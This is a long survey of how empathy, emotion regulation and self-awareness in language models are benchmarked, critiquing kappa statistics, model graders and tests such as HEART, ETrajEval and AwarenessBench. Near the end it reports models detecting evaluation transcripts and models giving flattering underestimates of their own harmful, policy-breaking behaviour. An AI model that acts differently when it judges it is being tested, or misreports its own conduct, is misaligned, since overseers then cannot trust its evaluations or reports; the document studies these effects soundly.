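If at least two people rate the same replies, researchers can measure agreement. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, because raters who call nearly everything empathic will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

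$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed proportion of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose two raters judge 50 replies, and each calls 40 of them empathic. They agree that 34 are empathic and that 4 are not, so they agree on 38 of the 50, or 76%. If they had each picked their 40 at random, they would have agreed on

$$p_e = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

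of the replies, and therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.76 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.25$$

If each rater had instead called 25 replies empathic, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 76% would give a kappa of 0.52.

On a scale with several points, ratings of 4 and 5 disagree less than ratings of 1 and 5. A weighted version of kappa accounts for this by squaring the distance between the ratings, so a difference of four points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one.

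Finally, the researchers combine the ratings into a score, usually an average or a median. This reduces the influence of any one rater but hides disagreement. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3, although in the first case one rater may have found the reply cold and another moving.

### Experts, crowd workers and a model

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of human and model graders. It uses 50 conversations from each of four datasets, including EPITOME. In each conversation, one person describes a problem and another tries to help. Three communication experts and Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 21 questions in the four rubrics. The paper also uses ratings from crowd workers, most of which came from the studies that created the datasets.

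The table gives weighted kappa for some of the questions. The first column of figures is the median kappa for the three pairs of experts. The second compares the experts' median rating with the model's rating, and the third compares it with the crowd's average.

| What the raters judged | Expert and expert | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
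| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Shifts the focus to the supporter | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Communicates understanding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Shows understanding of feelings (one overall rating) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
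| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agreed most about behaviour visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less about whether a reply communicates understanding. Across all 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between experts and the model, and 0.33 between experts and the crowd. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the models as almost as good as experts.

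"Almost" is the right word, although 0.60 is higher than 0.58. The model's ratings were compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's rating, so the model had an easier target. If two experts agree at 0.58, a standard formula puts the reliability of three experts' average at about 0.81. A fourth expert of the same quality should then agree with that average at about

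$$\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.81} \approx 0.68$$

This estimate is rough, because it treats kappa as a correlation and the median as an average, but it suggests that the model did somewhat worse than another expert would have. Gemini also had an advantage over the crowd workers, since its prompt included three expert-scored examples from each dataset.

Gemini's worst result was on dismissing emotions, which matters because a dismissive reply can hurt someone. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Four crowd workers each labelled it differently, as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, showing understanding and dismissing emotions. Gemini agreed with the experts on this conversation but often disagreed with them across the dataset, with a kappa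 of 0.17. Kappa tends to be lower when a behaviour is rare, but the experts reached 0.49 on the same conversations.

Agreement with experts also doesn't show that a grader knows how the person felt. In one of the datasets, the people who had described their problems also rated how understood, validated and cared for the replies made them feel. The median agreement with their ratings, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.33 for the crowd and only 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both the crowd and the people seeking support were being generous. That could have raised their agreement, since weighted kappa tends to be higher when raters use the same part of the scale, and the crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Even so, the expert ratings were a poor guide to what the recipients reported, and a model trained or prompted to match experts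 would probably be a poor guide too.

### Choosing the better of two replies

Raters who use a five-point scale differently may still agree on which of two replies is better. *HEART* (2026) uses pairwise judgements to compare people with models. It has 300 conversations in which someone seeks emotional support, and the task is to write the supporter's next message in one to three sentences. Twelve people wrote 900 replies, three for each conversation. Human judges then compared pairs of replies without knowing who had written them, with five judgements per pair.

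To turn such choices into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each writer $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

GPT-5 came first with 1612 points on a scale like the one used to rate chess players, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The best human replies had 1510. In direct comparisons between a person's reply and a model's, human judges chose the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, with the rest tied.

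GPT-5's first place is surprising because it won only 1.4% of its decided comparisons with Kimi K2 in the English conversations studied by Lv and colleagues, yet beat the same model in *HEART*. The length limit may explain much of the difference. A three-sentence reply has no room for a menu of options, which is what Lv and colleagues disliked in GPT-5's replies. The two studies also used different conversations, which could also have affected the results. Empathy rankings evidently depend a lot on the conditions of the test.

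Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also judged the pairs. They agreed with human judges 78.7% of the time, while human judges agreed with one another 79.5% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.57 and 0.59. In cases without a clear human consensus, agreement between models and people fell to 61.3%. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a judge can't agree with everyone when people are split.

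When the models disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm replies that ignored the details of the conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." The models also agreed with one another 85.9% of the time, more than they agreed with people, so using a panel of models as graders would probably not remove this preference for generic warmth.

The exact figures warrant some caution. Several of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model, Polaris 4.0, came second. *HEART* also gives conflicting accounts of its method. It reports 15 human judges in one place and eight in another, and it states both that the judges saw the rubric and that they did not. It also reports ties, although its rules forbid them. If judges could declare a tie, chance agreement would be below 50% and the kappas would change.

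### Labels from the person in the conversation

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from the people the replies were addressed to, whereas the judges in *HEART* were onlookers. Eleven adults in the United States held 200 conversations with language models on assigned topics such as debt, siblings or dating, without knowing which model they were talking to. After each conversation, they reviewed it turn by turn, marked changes in their mood, and recorded what the model had done and what they would have preferred. They also wrote their own ideal version of each reply and compared it with two versions by the model.

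These records are an answer key. A new model reads the conversation and predicts what the participant felt and preferred, and a program checks the predictions. People need to do their part only once, whereas GDPval's method needs new expert judgements for every model. Participants earned $20 an hour plus $50 for every ten accepted conversations, and the researchers expected each conversation to take 30 to 90 minutes. At those rates, 200 conversations cost between $3,000 and $7,000 in payments to participants, not counting recruitment, software and staff.

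Predicting preferences was hard. Models had to say which of two replies the participant preferred, so guessing would have been right half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 64.6% of the time, GPT-5.5 53.8% and Qwen 2.5 72B 45.0%. Three people tried the same task on seven of the conversations and scored 50.0%, 63.1% and 72.2%. They agreed little with one another, with pairs matching on between 49.1% (kappa −0.02) and 62.6% (kappa 0.23) of preferences.

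One of the three people happened to be the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, this person matched their own earlier preferences, which served as the answer key, only 60% of the time. A single conversation can't establish how consistent people are, but if many participants are this inconsistent, nobody could score near 100%, and Opus 4.7's 64.6% is better than it looks.

The models' predictions also matched participants' emotions less closely when the participants had a mental health diagnosis. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions averaged 0.20 for the five participants with a diagnosis and 0.31 for the six without one. With groups this small, a few unusual people could have produced the difference. If it holds up in larger samples, an average score across all participants would hide a weakness that affects people who may especially need support.

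Predicting which reply someone prefers is different from writing one. At each turn, the tested model also drafts its own reply. Another model, Mistral Large, grades these drafts, which the participants never saw. The grades correlated at only 0.12 with accuracy in predicting preferences. They could still be right, because a model could write well and predict badly, but there are no human ratings of the drafts to check them against.

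The grades also seem to depend on things other than empathy. In a smaller test with 25 conversations, the models received the participant's psychological profile. Opus 4.7 predicted preferences more accurately than in the main test, yet the average grade for its drafts fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Lubrano and colleagues think the format of its output interfered with the grading.

### Biased graders and tired ones

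A model grader may favour long replies, the reply it sees first, or replies by models from its own family. *HEART* tries to prevent all three by shuffling the order of the replies, reminding judges to disregard length, and having no model judge replies from its own family. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the results don't show how strong the biases would have been without them.

There is little sign that models used as graders simply rank their own answers first. GPT-4 came fifth of eleven on EmotionQueen, which it also graded, and Mistral Large ranked its own drafts eighth of eleven in the test by Lubrano and colleagues. Both could still favor their own answers to a smaller degree, since nobody knows how human graders would have ranked them.

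Defenders of model graders can reply that people are also biased and inconsistent, and that they get tired. Lubrano and colleagues had 36 yes-or-no questions about each reply and used a model to suggest the relevant ones, to avoid exhausting participants. Participants still often preferred short conversations. Kumar and colleagues offer, as one explanation for the poor agreement among crowd workers, that they may have put in less effort than experts.

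On most of the 21 questions, the model was closer to the experts than the crowd was. This is a strong argument against cheap human ratings, because a laboratory that can't afford experts will usually have to choose between a model and a crowd. It is a weaker argument against asking recipients. Their reports may be generous and inconsistent, but they are evidence of how the recipients felt, which a more consistent grader can only estimate.

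### What can be scored without people

Programs can now score how well a model recognizes a person's feelings, preferably by comparing its answers with labels from that person. They can also score how well a model predicts what the person would like to hear, but the answer key is noisy, and someone has to collect new labels to use a test with a different group of people or kind of conversation.

Model graders can replace experts in judging visible parts of a reply, such as whether it asks a question, gives advice or turns the conversation to the supporter. The usual check of model grades against human grades should be done separately for each question, because an average over the whole rubric would have hidden Gemini's trouble spotting dismissive replies. Until models get better at this, people need to look for those replies themselves. People should also decide close cases between a specific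 reply and a generically warm one.

Only the person who receives a newly written reply can say whether it made them feel understood, and even they may not know at the time whether it helped them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports researchers' warnings that support that always agrees could weaken people's relationships if they use it as a replacement for those relationships. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to detect this effect, because each reply might deserve full marks when graded separately.

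## Emotion regulation

Emotion regulation involves changing someone's mood, which an empathic reply can fail to do even when it makes them feel understood. Several of the newer tests draw on James Gross's process model, in which an emotion develops in steps. A situation arises, and the person pays attention to part of it, interprets it, and responds. Each of the five families of strategies in the example of the dinner with relatives acts at a different step.

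*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an exhausted project manager who receives a harsh email from another department, accusing the manager of supplying wrong information and demanding an immediate correction. The manager could have avoided reading it that evening by keeping the inbox closed (situation selection). Once the email is open, they can phone the sender and agree on what needs correcting (situation modification). They can concentrate on the disputed figures and ignore the accusations (attentional deployment). They can decide that the sender is upset about a delay, and that one wrong figure doesn't make anybody incompetent (cognitive change, or reappraisal). If they are still angry, they can breathe slowly and write a calm reply (response modulation), which also takes inhibitory control.

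No strategy is best in every situation. Reappraisal does little good if someone's figures really are wrong and another department is waiting for them. *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a support agent that uses how much control the user has to help decide whether to suggest changing the situation or changing how the user sees it.

A test could present a language model with a manager who is angry about a colleague's insult. It could measure three things separately: whether the model knows that phoning the colleague is wiser than sending back an insult, whether it can help the manager calm down over a long conversation, and whether its own work stays accurate when the manager takes the anger out on it. Researchers can measure the third by comparing the model's behaviour under calm and emotional conditions, without deciding whether models feel anything.

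### Keyed tests of emotional knowledge

Psychologists have tests of emotional knowledge with an answer key. An item might describe a manager's email and ask which of four reactions would be most effective. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models averaged 81% correct, while people averaged 56%.

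The researchers also had ChatGPT write new versions of the tests, which more than 400 people took. In AlphaGalileo's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, Schlegel says that the new tests were as reliable, clear and realistic as the originals. However, the study found that the two sets were not statistically equivalent in clarity, realism or internal consistency, although the differences were small. People's scores on the original and new tests correlated at 0.46, which is modest for two tests of the same ability, but measurement error would have lowered the correlation.

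Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions and how to regulate them. This supports the view that tests with answer keys had already filled part of the gap in benchmark coverage. Momentè and colleagues listed no usable test for emotion regulation, but if the entry had been "knowledge of emotion regulation", a program could have scored the answers. However, the 81% is an average over five tests, not a score for regulation alone, and the models may have seen items or discussions of these established tests in training.

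Knowing the right reaction is also different from helping someone, and Lv and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two. In their questions with set answers, models must recognise and predict emotions, choose a socially suitable response, and judge how serious a suicide risk is. Their conversational items include a group on regulation. In one, a user's father needs risky heart surgery, the family disagrees, and the user hates themselves for being indecisive. The preferred reply tells the user "You are not being indecisive. You are being careful" and suggests starting with what to ask the doctor, while the worse reply gives general advice to gather information and talk to the family.

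Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the replies in pairs, and the researchers turned its choices into chess-style ratings. The table shows the English results.

| Model | Keyed questions (%) | Regulation rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4 | 567 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8 | 1474 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4 | 1063 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7 | 962 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1 | 957 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9 | 1602 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0 | 1231 |
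| GLM-4.5 | 43.7 | 1112 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.8 | 740 |

The two columns rank 18 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order and 18 in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau is 0. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and none of the keyed questions is directly about regulation strategies. Still, a laboratory that used the keyed score to choose a model for emotional support would have picked the one with the lowest regulation rating.

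Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge. Lv and colleagues chose it after comparing several candidate judges with professional counsellors. It ranked its own English replies last, so it is very unlikely to have favoured them.

The regulation ratings also depend on language. GPT-5 came second in English, well above its eighth place for conversation overall, but its rating in Chinese was 870, near the bottom. Gemini's rating was 567 in English and 979 in Chinese. The criteria explicitly reward reframing a harmful belief, so they favour cognitive change over other strategies. A model that sensibly told the user to let a sibling handle the doctors for an hour might get a lower rating.

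### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

A reply can be warm and sensible without containing a strategy for regulating emotion. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric to score replies from 1 to 5 on how well they apply one. The grader sees a list of eight strategies, including reappraisal, distraction, problem solving and social support, but doesn't know which one the reply was supposed to use. Telling the manager only that their anger is understandable would score 1, because it offers sympathy but no way of changing the emotion. A reply that mixes a breathing exercise with hints of reappraisal might score 3. To score 5, a reply has to apply one dominant strategy to the event in concrete steps, such as going through the email to separate the factual complaint from the insult.

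The rubric measures whether a strategy is recognisable but does not assess whether it is wise. A reply that clearly taught the manager to suppress every unwelcome thought could score 5, while a good counsellor might lose points for combining two strategies.

Jiang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 apply the rubric to replies that GPT-5-mini wrote while the benchmark was being built. They tested other models differently. Each model received a description of a distressing event, in most conditions along with earlier conversations that hinted at the user's personality. It had to pick a strategy that suited both the event and the user's personality, then write a reply. Models that had only been prompted also named their strategy in a separate field, and their score depended on that label. A model could write "reappraisal" in the field, offer only sympathy in the reply, and still be scored as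 correct. Applying the rubric to these replies would have revealed the mismatch.

Average accuracy ranged from 18% to 24% across the methods, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among eight strategies. Models that saw no earlier conversations got 21%, so the hints about personality helped little. Further training on example replies made the models' wording more like the reference replies, which would have raised their scores in an automated wording comparison, but left strategy accuracy at 18%.

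These scores are weak evidence that models choose bad strategies, because the answer key is doubtful. Jiang and colleagues based the key on correlations between personality traits and strategies. For users high in neuroticism, the tendency toward strong and lasting negative emotions, the key's answer is always avoidance or suppression, but these people may use such strategies often without benefiting from them. They make up 26 of the 128 test cases, and a model that never recommended either strategy would get all 26 wrong. The researchers describe the links between traits and strategies as weak assumptions that a user's stated preferences should override.

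### Following a simulated user's mood

Tan and colleagues' benchmark, ETrajEval, measures whether the user's mood improves over a long conversation, without choosing a correct reply in advance. It has 328 emotional contexts, covering work, relationships, personal struggles and life circumstances, and 1,152 disturbance events that make matters worse. In one context, a colleague has been spreading rumours about an employee. At turn 11, the employee loses a core project to that colleague. At turn 21, the manager criticises them in an email to the whole team, and at turn 31 they see a photograph of a team tea they weren't invited to.

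The researchers tested 18 models in 118 of the contexts, for 40 turns each, with zero, one or three events. GPT-4o played the user and only it was told of an event, so the tested model had to infer from the user's next message that something had happened. The tested model was also told which strategy to use, such as cognitive change. ETrajEval therefore mostly measures how well a model applies a strategy, not whether it would have chosen that strategy itself.

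After each turn, another program estimates the user's mood. It is a reward model, which researchers normally use to rate answers. Here it rates how well two statements fit the conversation, one saying that the user's emotion is positive and the other that it is negative. If the ratings are $l_{pos}$ and $l_{neg}$, the mood score is

$$P = \frac{e^{l_{pos}/10}}{e^{l_{pos}/10} + e^{l_{neg}/10}}$$

If the negative statement gets 5 and the positive one gets 1, the score is 0.40. Without the division by 10, it would be 0.02, and nearly every message would appear either extremely negative or extremely positive.

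Tan and colleagues worry that a stable trait, such as a gloomy personality, could lower the user's mood both before and after a reply and make the two moods look causally related. They therefore average $P$ over eight possible previous moods, rather than giving the reward model its own estimate of the previous mood. They draw the eight moods from a bell curve and describe each in words ("a somewhat negative emotion"). The centre of the curve starts negative and moves toward neutral as the conversation continues.

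This last step itself produces some of the measured improvement in mood. Late in a conversation, the reward model receives the user's message with a more neutral description of the previous mood, whatever the tested model has done. This helps all models equally, so it has little effect on comparisons between them. But it weakens the finding that, without disturbances, models brought users back to a neutral mood fairly quickly.

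### From moods to a score

The result is a series of moods $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$, each between 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues treat it as a first-order Markov process, in which the chance of each next mood depends only on the current one. To describe such a process, one sorts the moods into a few states and counts the moves between them. If the user was in a low mood ten times and moved to a neutral one four of those times, the estimated probability of that move is 0.4. Together, these probabilities form a transition matrix.

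This assumption is strong. If the employee in the rumour case is equally miserable after the first and third humiliations, a first-order process treats the two moments as identical, even though recovery is probably harder after the third.

The main measure is just the average mood over all turns after the start. The second, Emotional Trajectory Volatility (ETV), is meant to reward models that lift users out of low moods and keep them from sinking back. In theory it compares the probability of each upward move with that of the reverse move. But 40 turns are too few to estimate a detailed matrix, so Tan and colleagues treat every observed mood as a state of its own. Each move that occurred then has a probability of 1 and its reverse a probability of 0, and the measure becomes

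$$ETV = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1 - s_{t-1})(s_t - s_{t-1})$$

For the moods 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the average mood after the start is 0.5, and

$$ETV = \frac{0.7 \times 0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.2}{3} = 0.07$$

The factor $1 - s_{t-1}$ gives more weight to changes that begin from a low mood. It also has an effect that the researchers don't discuss. Rearranging the formula gives

$$T \times ETV = (s_T - s_0) - \frac{s_T^2 - s_0^2}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t - s_{t-1})^2$$

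The first two terms depend only on the user's starting and final moods, while the last grows with every swing in either direction. A user whose mood stays at 0.3 produces an ETV of 0, while one whose mood goes from 0.3 to 0.6 and back produces 0.045. If two models bring a user from the same starting mood to the same final mood, the one whose user has the more erratic mood along the way scores higher. ETV is therefore a poor measure of stable support, and the average mood is easier to interpret.

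The user's average mood in English, multiplied by 100, ranged from 33.9 with Mistral Small 3.2 to 49.0 with Kimi K2. At 50, positive and negative fit the mood equally well, so the average was slightly negative even with the best model. Size made little difference among the Qwen3 models. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.6 and the 235-billion-parameter model scored 47.2. A version of GPT-4o came second with 48.9, but another version of GPT-4o played the user, which may have raised the score.

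Most models also scored higher in English than in Chinese. Tan and colleagues attribute the gap to the models, but the mood estimates were less accurate in Chinese, matching human labels of positive or negative for 75% of Chinese dialogues and 90% of English ones. Even these figures come from fairly clear cases, because the researchers removed neutral dialogues and kept only those on which every annotator agreed. The correction for stable traits raised accuracy by 2.7 points in Chinese and 0.2 in English, where the gain was about two dialogues out of 836.

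### What the simulated user leaves out

A simulated user can't act on advice. The manager in ETrajEval can say that phoning the colleague is a good idea, but no call takes place, and the next event happens as scheduled. The simulation can therefore show only whether strategies that change the situation sound helpful, not whether they work. Distraction may have an unfair advantage, because a user talking about something pleasant writes more positive messages even if the problem is unchanged. This could be one reason attentional deployment lifted moods fastest in Tan and colleagues' results.

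For 14 days, 19 adults talked to Quan and colleagues' agent about events in their lives and rated their mood before and after each session, with 1,093 sessions in total. Pleasantness rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 9, and by 1.3 points in sessions that began in a low mood. The agent used all of Gross's families of strategies except situation selection, and the gains did not differ detectably between the four it used.

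The study had no comparison group, so the rise can't be confidently attributed to the agent. People who feel unusually bad tend to feel better later whatever they do, and one participant said that just writing a problem down made it feel smaller. The study also recorded whether people followed the advice after the conversation. In 44 follow-up answers, people had tried the suggestion with a good result in 24 cases, had not tried it in eight and could not remember it in three. In the rest, they had followed it partly or with mixed results, or had already planned to do it. One participant could not follow the advice because the suggested drink was unavailable at five in the morning.

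The participants' ratings also show that a single scale from negative to positive misses changes in energy. People who started anxious became calmer as they felt better, whereas those who started dejected became more energetic. When Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the participants' state from their words, it tracked pleasantness fairly well (a correlation of 0.68) but energy poorly (0.24). ETrajEval doesn't measure energy, and a text-based estimate of it would probably be unreliable.

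People can also lose interest, whereas a simulated user keeps talking for all 40 turns. The participants wrote less as the days went by, partly because they had learned how to use the agent, but one said they shared less after the agent gave repetitive advice.

### A model's own behaviour under emotional pressure

Testing a model's stability under pressure requires a task unrelated to emotion, which the model performs in both a neutral and an emotional context. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the Iowa Gambling Task in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* In this task, a player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. The other two pay only $50 per draw but are profitable. The player has to learn this from experience and stop drawing from the $100 decks.

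To induce an emotion, the researchers had the model write a short scene that would make someone angry, sad, anxious or happy, without naming the emotion. They then put the scene into the conversation before the game, as if it were the model's own account. They tested four open-weight models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, each in three agent designs that handle past results differently, and ran each combination 18 times.

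On average, the emotions did not significantly change how well the models played. In the human experiment that Ho and colleagues followed, people in a happy mood improved quickly early in the game, and those in a sad mood improved more gradually.

Anger affected some models' choices. After a poor first 20 draws, GPT-oss-20b usually corrected itself less in the next 20 if it had written an angry scene. With the simplest agent design, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 draws earlier in the anger condition (p = 0.0003). Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the p-value is still only 0.0036 after correcting for the 12 combinations of model and agent tested. With the same design, GPT-oss-20b explored more and settled later. None of these changes in exploration consistently made later choices better or worse.

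It isn't clear that anger caused the differences. The agents in the neutral condition apparently played the game without any scene in the conversation. A dull story of the same length might also have made Qwen2.5-7B settle earlier. Giving the neutral agents such a story would separate the effect of emotion from that of extra text.

When emotional text has no average effect on a model's choices, it is hard to tell whether the model is regulating emotion well. A calm person playing cards after an insult may have controlled their anger or may never have been angry. Likewise, a model's choices may stay the same because training has made it resist emotional distractions, or because a short emotional scene has little influence after dozens of rounds of wins and losses. Stable behaviour may be enough for a company deploying an agent, but treating it as a measure of regulation requires some evidence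 that the emotional text was pushing the model toward worse choices.

### Questionnaires written for people

Questionnaires seem to offer that evidence. Ho and colleagues cite *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ziv Ben-Zion and others, 2025), which reports that models' answers to standard emotional questionnaires change with the emotional state researchers induce in them. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Julian Coda-Forno and others in which inducing anxiety made models explore more and show more bias.

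The change in behaviour is the stronger of the two results. A person who reports feeling tense can draw on signs such as a racing heart or tight shoulders, and psychologists can check the report against them. A model asked how tense it feels after processing a frightening story may give the answer that fits the story, as it would for a character in a novel. The higher score would then show only that the text influenced the answer, which is true of almost anything a model writes.

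The way researchers phrase their questions can also determine the result. Ho and colleagues presented the scene as the model's own experience, partly to avoid replies such as "I do not have emotions". That is reasonable in an experiment on behaviour, but it discourages the one answer that would contradict the questionnaire's assumption that the model has emotions.

In the study's own data, the models' ratings of emotion were a poor guide to their behaviour. Before the game, six models rated the emotion in the study's scenes on one scale from unpleasant (−1) to pleasant (1) and another from calm (0) to highly activated (1). Angry scenes were on average 0.76 away from the neutral point, a large distance on these scales. By this measure the induction worked well, but when four of the six models went on to the gambling task, their overall results hardly changed. The ratings did establish that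 the models could recognise anger in a text.

The pressure in the experiment was also mild, because the scene appeared once and never changed. An angry user, by contrast, reacts to each reply and may get angrier when the model makes a mistake. Ho and colleagues suggest adding or removing emotional memories after particular wins and losses, which would show whether a model recovers from a setback or keeps playing worse.

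## Self-awareness and social problem-solving

Newer tests of self-awareness avoid the weakness of emotional questionnaires by asking about facts researchers can check, such as a choice the model made earlier or whether its last answer was right. Each test defines self-awareness differently, and under most of these definitions a program can score the answers. Whether tests of social problem-solving need human graders also depends on the definition, because a test can score either a group's answer or its conversation.

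### Recalling intentions in a game of Avalon

The self-awareness dataset that Momentè and colleagues set aside is *InterIntent* (2024). In it, Liu, Anand and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play Avalon, a game in which three loyal players try to complete quests while two evil players secretly try to make them fail. On each turn, a player picks two or three intentions from a list, such as casting suspicion on an innocent player, then writes private thoughts and speaks to the group.

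After the game, the model receives the record of a round, including its own thoughts and speech, and must identify the intentions it was following. A program compares the model's list with the recorded list of intentions it chose and calculates an F1 score, which is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two lists. If the model chose three intentions and later named two of them and no others, the score would be 4/5, or 80%. Liu and colleagues call this ability self-awareness and state that scoring it requires no human annotation.

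Five master's students in computer science graded two other parts of the dataset. They judged whether each chosen intention made sense in the game, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the thoughts and speech carried it out. Liu and colleagues call this second ability self-regulation and define it as guiding one's thoughts, behaviour and feelings, which may be why Momentè and colleagues cited no separate dataset for emotion regulation. But the need for human graders did not justify leaving the entry for self-awareness empty.

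A better reason to doubt the test is that reading comprehension is enough to do well on it. GPT-4 scored 83.8% on its own intentions, and three students who read the game records scored 83.3%, though they knew nothing else about GPT-4. Liu and colleagues note that the private thoughts often state the intentions explicitly. When GPT-4 had to guess the intentions of other GPT-4 players from their speech alone, its score fell to 46.9%, while people scored 65.2%. A test of self-awareness should require something that a well-informed outsider could not work out equally well.

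### Knowledge of one's own situation

Questions about what a model is and where it is running have definite answers. The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) contains many such questions, and *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses three of its tasks. In one item, the model chooses the more viable plan for persuading someone, either replying thoughtfully to their messages or relying on charm, wit and beauty. The first is correct because a language model has no physical appearance. In the other two tasks, the model judges whether it is probably being evaluated and which of two passages it is more likely to have written.

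*AwarenessBench* has two further tests of self-awareness, and both have scoring rules that reward the wrong thing. In the self-image test, the model answers a question such as "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?" ten times, and its score is the sum of the squared shares of the different answers. Eight answers of vanilla and two of chocolate give $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and ten of vanilla give 1. The score measures how consistent the model's answers are, and an operator can make them more consistent by changing the setting that controls randomness.

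In the test of knowledge boundaries, the model answers a hard question and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it can solve it. It gets a point if its solution is right and it answered "Yes", or if its solution is wrong and it answered "No". A model that solves 10% of the questions can therefore score 90% by always answering "No".

Li and colleagues tested 18 models and gave 36 people a shorter version of the tests. On that version, the best model scored 66.8 overall, while engineers, the highest-scoring of the three human groups, averaged 66.7. The researchers conclude that most models are well behind people in self-awareness. However, they left two of the four self-awareness tests out of the shorter version because these don't transfer to people, and they set the human score for recognising one's own writing at 100% after a pilot. Only the knowledge-boundary test provides a measured human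 score.

Other benchmarks define the ability even more narrowly. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) treats self-awareness as knowing which parts of a task require outside tools. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) uses 2,226 facts to compare what a model knows with what it says it knows. This matters when testing a financial strategy on past events that the model may remember. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. The models scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that they recognise the signs of an evaluation, but an outsider could learn to do the same from the transcripts.

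### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models (some of them the same model with and without reasoning) behaved in nine evaluations. One evaluation measures, for each academic subject, how often the model gives in when a user disputes a correct answer. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and, for comparison, those of capable AI agents in general. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the model's measured behaviour.

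| What the model received | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself gave no advantage. With the exact questions, the average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour even better, at 0.35. That comparison is a little unfair, since an average of many answers is steadier than one answer. But even individually, each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than that of other models.

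On tests of whether agents break company policy, up to about 97% of the reliably measured variation was specific to the model, which counts against the explanation that models did badly because they all behave alike. The only consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers were more flattering. They estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

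### Reports about internal states

A model's internal state is harder to check than its behaviour, but researchers can create one and then ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey used a method called concept injection. The experimenter finds a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, adds it while the model is working on something unrelated, and asks whether the model notices anything unusual. The experimenter knows what was added and when, and can therefore check the model's answer.

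When a concept was injected into large Claude models, they sometimes reported that something was unusual and occasionally named the concept. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), they raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because a model that was only producing plausible reports of strange thoughts would also have produced some in those 100 trials.

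But noticing a disturbance may not amount to observing one's own thoughts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* describes the objection that models may be detecting only that something is wrong, since they can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to the text they received. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore requires that the model's report be accurate and that the injected state cause it by an internal route. A model that writes an odd word, reads it back and concludes that something is wrong does not qualify. In the test, the visible text stays the same and the model must identify the position where the disturbance occurred, so the text provides no clue.

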